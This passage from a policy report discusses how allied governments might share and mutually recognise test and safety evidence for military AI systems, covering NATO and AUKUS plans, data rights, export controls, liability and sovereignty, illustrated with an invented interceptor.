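An agreement covering safety evidence for learned components may exist outside DOT&E's list, which ends in September 2025 and includes only American test arrangements. GAO's *International Agreements* (2026) counts 303 international arrangements related to defence acquisition that the United States made from 2021 to 2025, and governments keep some agreements secret. A project team should therefore ask its ministry whether a newer or classified agreement exists before repeating an ally's tests.

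### What NATO and AUKUS have planned

NATO's revised AI strategy, issued in July 2024, calls for key parts of an "Alliance-wide" system for testing and evaluating AI. The system would use test centres linked to the Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic (DIANA), NATO's programme for developing new technology with companies. NATO also wants to recommend a baseline of good practice for testing and certification.

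These plans could give members common methods and access to more test sites, but the strategy does not commit them to accept one another's results. NATO's principles for responsible AI call for testing throughout a system's life, including through "established NATO and/or national certification procedures". The "and/or" lets a member rely entirely on its own procedures. Physical test sites are easier to share. NATO reports that its Innovation Range in Latvia hosted a drone testing and demonstration event in 2026.

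AUKUS has only three members, compared with NATO's 32, and they already exchange models and drones in trials, so it should be able to go further than NATO. In July 2024 Douglas Jankovich of QinetiQ argued in the company's *AUKUS through a Test and Evaluation Lens* that the partners should agree on common principles for assurance to avoid duplicating work. They might eventually fund and staff joint test centres. QinetiQ sells test services and would presumably benefit, but the proposal is sensible. The partners' published accounts of their trials since then describe shared models and plans for a common test environment, but no duty to accept one another's safety evidence.

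Even rivals can agree on common terms and methods. CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) describes a white paper that American, Indian, European and Chinese experts completed after nearly two years of unofficial talks. *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV*, an unsigned list of recommendations on testing and evaluation, urges states to publish the criteria they use to decide how rigorous a test must be. It also recommends retesting a system before every move to a different operational environment. A government that followed this advice could use an ally's results to plan its own tests, but could not accept the ally's certificate in place of those tests.

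### Obstacles to an agreement

Governments hesitate to share test results that might reveal their weapons' weaknesses. They can partly solve this by agreeing in advance exactly what to exchange. American defence procurement agreements with allies can include annexes that list the technical data each side may receive. CSET cites a 1970 American-Israeli annex that covered software development methods and the testing of new technologies. An annex for the invented interceptor might let A send its error rates on crewed aircraft for each kind of weather but withhold the more sensitive figures on missed drones. B would then have to measure its own drone detection rate.

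Sometimes a government has no right to share the evidence. CSET notes that most American defence contracts leave data rights with the contractor, and governments can exchange only data they own. The original contract should therefore let the buyer give named allies the test results, the failure records and a locked copy of the network. The supplier will probably charge for this, but it may also sell more interceptors if allies can check the evidence.

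Export controls apply even if the government and the supplier both want to share. Under American rules, technical data about a weapon usually need official permission before they go abroad. Since September 2024, approved organisations in the United States, Australia and Britain have been able to exchange many defence items without individual licences, but some technologies remain excluded. The exemption does not cover Germany or Japan. A project planning to share evidence should find out early whether the weights, the training data and the test results each need permission, because a licence that takes three months would arrive after the next quarterly release.

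Differences in treaty obligations are harder to remove. Britain still has to carry out its own Article 36 review of an American weapon, but its lawyers can use American error rates. Exchanging facts therefore causes fewer legal problems than exchanging conclusions. It is also better engineering, because the receiving government can reweight an error rate but not a legal opinion.

Liability needs a clear rule as well. Suppose B relies on A's results, A's labels are wrong, and the interceptor shoots down an airliner over B. The victims' families will probably hold B responsible first, because its officials chose to field the weapon. But if A might have to pay for every accident abroad, it has good reason to share nothing. A fair agreement could make A responsible for keeping honest, complete records and warning B promptly about errors, and B responsible for deciding to rely on those records.

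The most fundamental objection is that a government should never let another country decide what is safe for its own people. The MAWA Forum accepts this and holds that one state cannot transfer its regulatory responsibility to another. Its process lets each authority refuse an ally's approval. This limits the savings, because an authority that rechecks everything gains nothing from the agreement. Governments could keep the right to refuse but agree to give reasons. If B rejected A's results for the interceptor, it would have to identify the evidence it doubted and the test that would resolve the doubt. A could then run that one test instead of starting again, and the result might also benefit A's own bases.
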